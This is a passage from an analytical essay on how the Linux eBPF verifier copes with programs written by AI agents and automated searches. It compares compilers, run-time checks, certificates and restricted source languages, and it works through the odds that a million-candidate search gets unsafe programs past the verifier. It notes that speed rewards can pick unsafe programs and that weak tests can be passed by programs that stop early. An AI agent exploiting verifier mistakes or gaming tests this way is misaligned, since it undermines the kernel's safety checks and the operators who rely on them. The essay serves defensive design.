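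A compiler can do some of this work without a language model. *DOOM in the kernel, or fibers in eBPF* (ayles, 2026) describes BPF Capsule, which transforms ordinary C, C++ and some Rust programs into a form that the unmodified Linux verifier accepts, on kernels as old as 5.15. ayles used it to run DOOM inside the kernel, where a single run of the eBPF program calculates each step of the game and draws the complete picture. The database SQLite and the standard version of Python also run this way, and Python can inspect live network packets.

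Capsule's programs run somewhat slower as a result. But programmers don't have to restructure the source code by hand, so the verifier's restrictions create much less work for them. This weakens the case for removing the limits, but a whole Python interpreter can get past them, which also weakens the argument that they keep the kernel simple.

Being able to rewrite code easily helps only if the program still does the same thing afterwards. An agent could keep its rejected first draft and use a tool like Heimdall to compare it with the version that passed. The comparison would catch a rewrite that changed the results, but not a mistake already in the first draft.

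The agents that Starovoitov described gave up before any of this could help. Developers might solve that problem with better instructions or a compiler like Capsule, without changing the verifier. A human programmer who has to maintain the code may still prefer the simpler program that a more permissive verifier would accept.

An experiment could help choose between these approaches. Researchers could give two groups of identical agents the same new eBPF tasks and check the results with hidden tests. One group would use the current verifier with the new error messages, and the other would use a version with fewer limits and more run-time checks. The researchers would count the tasks each group completed correctly, treating abandoned tasks as failures, and measure the speed of the finished programs.

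They should also use a solver to find out which rejected drafts were safe. If most were safe and the rewrites often changed what the program did, Starovoitov would have a strong case. If agents nearly always found an equivalent program within a few attempts, there would be less reason to change the verifier. The speed measurements could still justify a change if satisfying the current verifier made the programs much slower.

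### A million attempts

An agent's ability to keep trying also creates a safety problem. Suppose the verifier has a few mistakes, and wrongly accepts one unsafe program in 100,000. If a search submits a million unsafe candidates, the expected number accepted is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

The table also shows the chance that at least one gets through, if each candidate has the same independent chance:

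| Unsafe candidates submitted | Average number accepted | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |

A developer submitting 20 unsafe versions every working day would take about 200 years to reach a million, while a program submitting one every tenth of a second would take about 28 hours.

A search that keeps whatever programs the verifier accepts can find mistakes in the verifier without looking for them. Researchers who test the verifier with fuzzers do much the same thing, but they check the accepted programs for violations. A search for a useful program may check only whether the program works and how fast it runs.

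Rewarding speed can make the problem worse. Suppose a search also submits a million safe candidates and the verifier accepts 950,000 of them. A program picked at random from all the accepted programs would have about a 1 in 95,000 chance of being one of the ten unsafe ones. But an unsafe program may be faster because it leaves out a check it needs, so a search that picks the fastest program could easily choose one of those ten.

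Real candidates also aren't independent, because many searches create new versions from earlier ones that passed. If the verifier wrongly accepts a program, it may well accept close variants for the same reason. If it accepts half of them, a thousand variants produce 500 accepted unsafe programs, while a thousand unrelated candidates would produce 0.01 on average. But a million nearly identical programs may never trigger one of the verifier's mistakes.

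A second checker can help keep out unsafe programs. *Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, a 2025 FOSDEM talk, proposes that a trusted system service compile every eBPF program from safe Rust before the verifier checks the bytecode. An unsafe program would then have to get past both the Rust compiler and the verifier. If each missed one in 100,000 unsafe programs and their mistakes were independent, an average of 0.0001 out of a million unsafe programs would get past both. If the compiler instead missed a tenth of the unsafe programs that the verifier missed, the average would be 1. However, either checker can also reject safe programs.

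Fixing the verifier's mistakes lowers the error rate. Torvalds wrote in November that much of the latest round of kernel fixes came from AI, and repeated Starovoitov's claim that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Rewriting the verifier could undo some of that progress, because new code usually brings new mistakes.

### A program that improves itself

As a thought experiment, suppose a packet-processing program runs alongside a search that keeps proposing changes to it. A new version replaces the current one if the verifier accepts it and it handles packets faster.

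The program can then improve only in ways the verifier can check. Over time it will probably contain more bit masks, repeated bounds checks and other patterns the verifier handles well. The verifier may never accept a better algorithm that depends on a relationship between two registers. Some improvements also need two changes, and if the first fails verification, the search never reaches the second.

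A looser verifier would let more of these improvements in, but it might also accept more unsafe changes. Suppose the search proposes 1,000 safe improvements, each worth one unit, and 10,000 unsafe changes:

| | Strict verifier | Looser verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe improvements rejected | 200 | 50 |
| Unsafe changes accepted, on average | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total loss if an unsafe change costs H units | 200 + 0.1H | 50 + H |

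The two losses are equal when H is about 167, so the strict verifier is better if one unsafe change does more harm than 167 improvements do good. The looser verifier may be better on a test machine that can restart after a crash. For a firewall on thousands of servers, H is probably far above 167.

Accepting an unsafe change may also harm later decisions. The change could corrupt the measurements that the search uses to compare versions, or even the verifier itself, making later results unreliable. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good change, the search can propose it again when the verifier improves.

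This calculation assumes that accepting more safe programs also means accepting more unsafe ones. Certificates and run-time checks are attempts to avoid that trade-off.

### Four policies and what they trust

Each possible policy for machine-written programs depends on different code being correct:

| Policy | What has to be correct | What happens if the verifier can't prove that a safe program is safe |
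|---|---|---|
| Keep the limits | verifier and helper functions | the kernel rejects it |
| Add run-time checks | verifier, helper functions, and the code that stops a program and cleans up | it loads but may run more slowly |
| Require certificates | proof checker, written safety rules and helper functions | it loads if someone finds a proof |
| Restrict the source language | compiler, its libraries, and the service that confirms where the program came from | it loads if the compiler accepts it |

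Keeping the limits sustains demand for unverified helper functions, so it may not be the most cautious policy. An agent can't add a helper to a running kernel by itself, but it can propose one to kernel developers, who then have more unverified code to review.

Run-time checks are better suited to enforcing limits on time and memory access than to enforcing rules about locks and kernel objects. If the tests are weak, a search could also produce programs that pass them by stopping early. Developers should therefore count every failed run-time check as a failed test, even if the kernel recovers.

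Certificates fit machine authors well, and a repeated search should find fewer mistakes in a small proof checker than in a large verifier. But Fink notes that researchers still have to work out how the checked bytecode relates to the machine code that the kernel produces from it. If the translation is wrong, a program with a valid proof can still do something unsafe, and so can a program accepted under any other policy that checks bytecode.

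Researchers are still working on certificates. The *Schedule* (2026) of the academic workshop eBPF'26 includes a paper by Yalu Cai and Santosh Nagarakatte on proof-carrying eBPF programs. But Linux still lacks the written safety policy that certificates need.

Restricting the source language can either replace the verifier's check of the bytecode or add to it. A search that submits Rust programs to Rex, including the panic-free version that Gattani describes, tests the compiler for mistakes. Under Starovoitov's rule, the verifier still checks the bytecode, so a compiler bug might cause a false rejection but shouldn't make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

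Starovoitov's rule therefore seems safer than Rex for programs by untrusted agents, if developers keep the strict rules for kernel memory and locks. The instruction budget is easier to give up, because it mainly keeps the kernel from spending too long on verification, and a verifier that merged paths and widened loops could also do that. Developers would still need some limit on verification time, since an agent can submit a very large program as easily as a small one.

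No policy can show that an accepted program does what its user wanted, or that it works well alongside other programs. *Virtualizing eBPF with Late-Binding* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two customers who share a server. One customer's program redirects certain packets to a second network interface, and the other's sends them back. The verifier accepts both programs, and each is reasonable by itself. Together they can send a single packet back and forth forever, which takes up the processor and brings down the network. Each run ends normally, so a limit on how long a program may run doesn't prevent this.

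Zhang and colleagues expect such conflicts to matter more as agents help customers update their eBPF programs more often. Their solution keeps each customer's programs separate and runs them only on that customer's events.

Some systems also require human approval. In Borkmann and Fastabend's design, an agent writes a security patch and test cases for it, but an operator has to sign the patch before servers will load it. The operator may not have long to read it, because Borkmann and Fastabend consider even 24 hours too slow for a critical bug. They cite a company that took 26 to 30 hours to block a security hole across its servers with eBPF.
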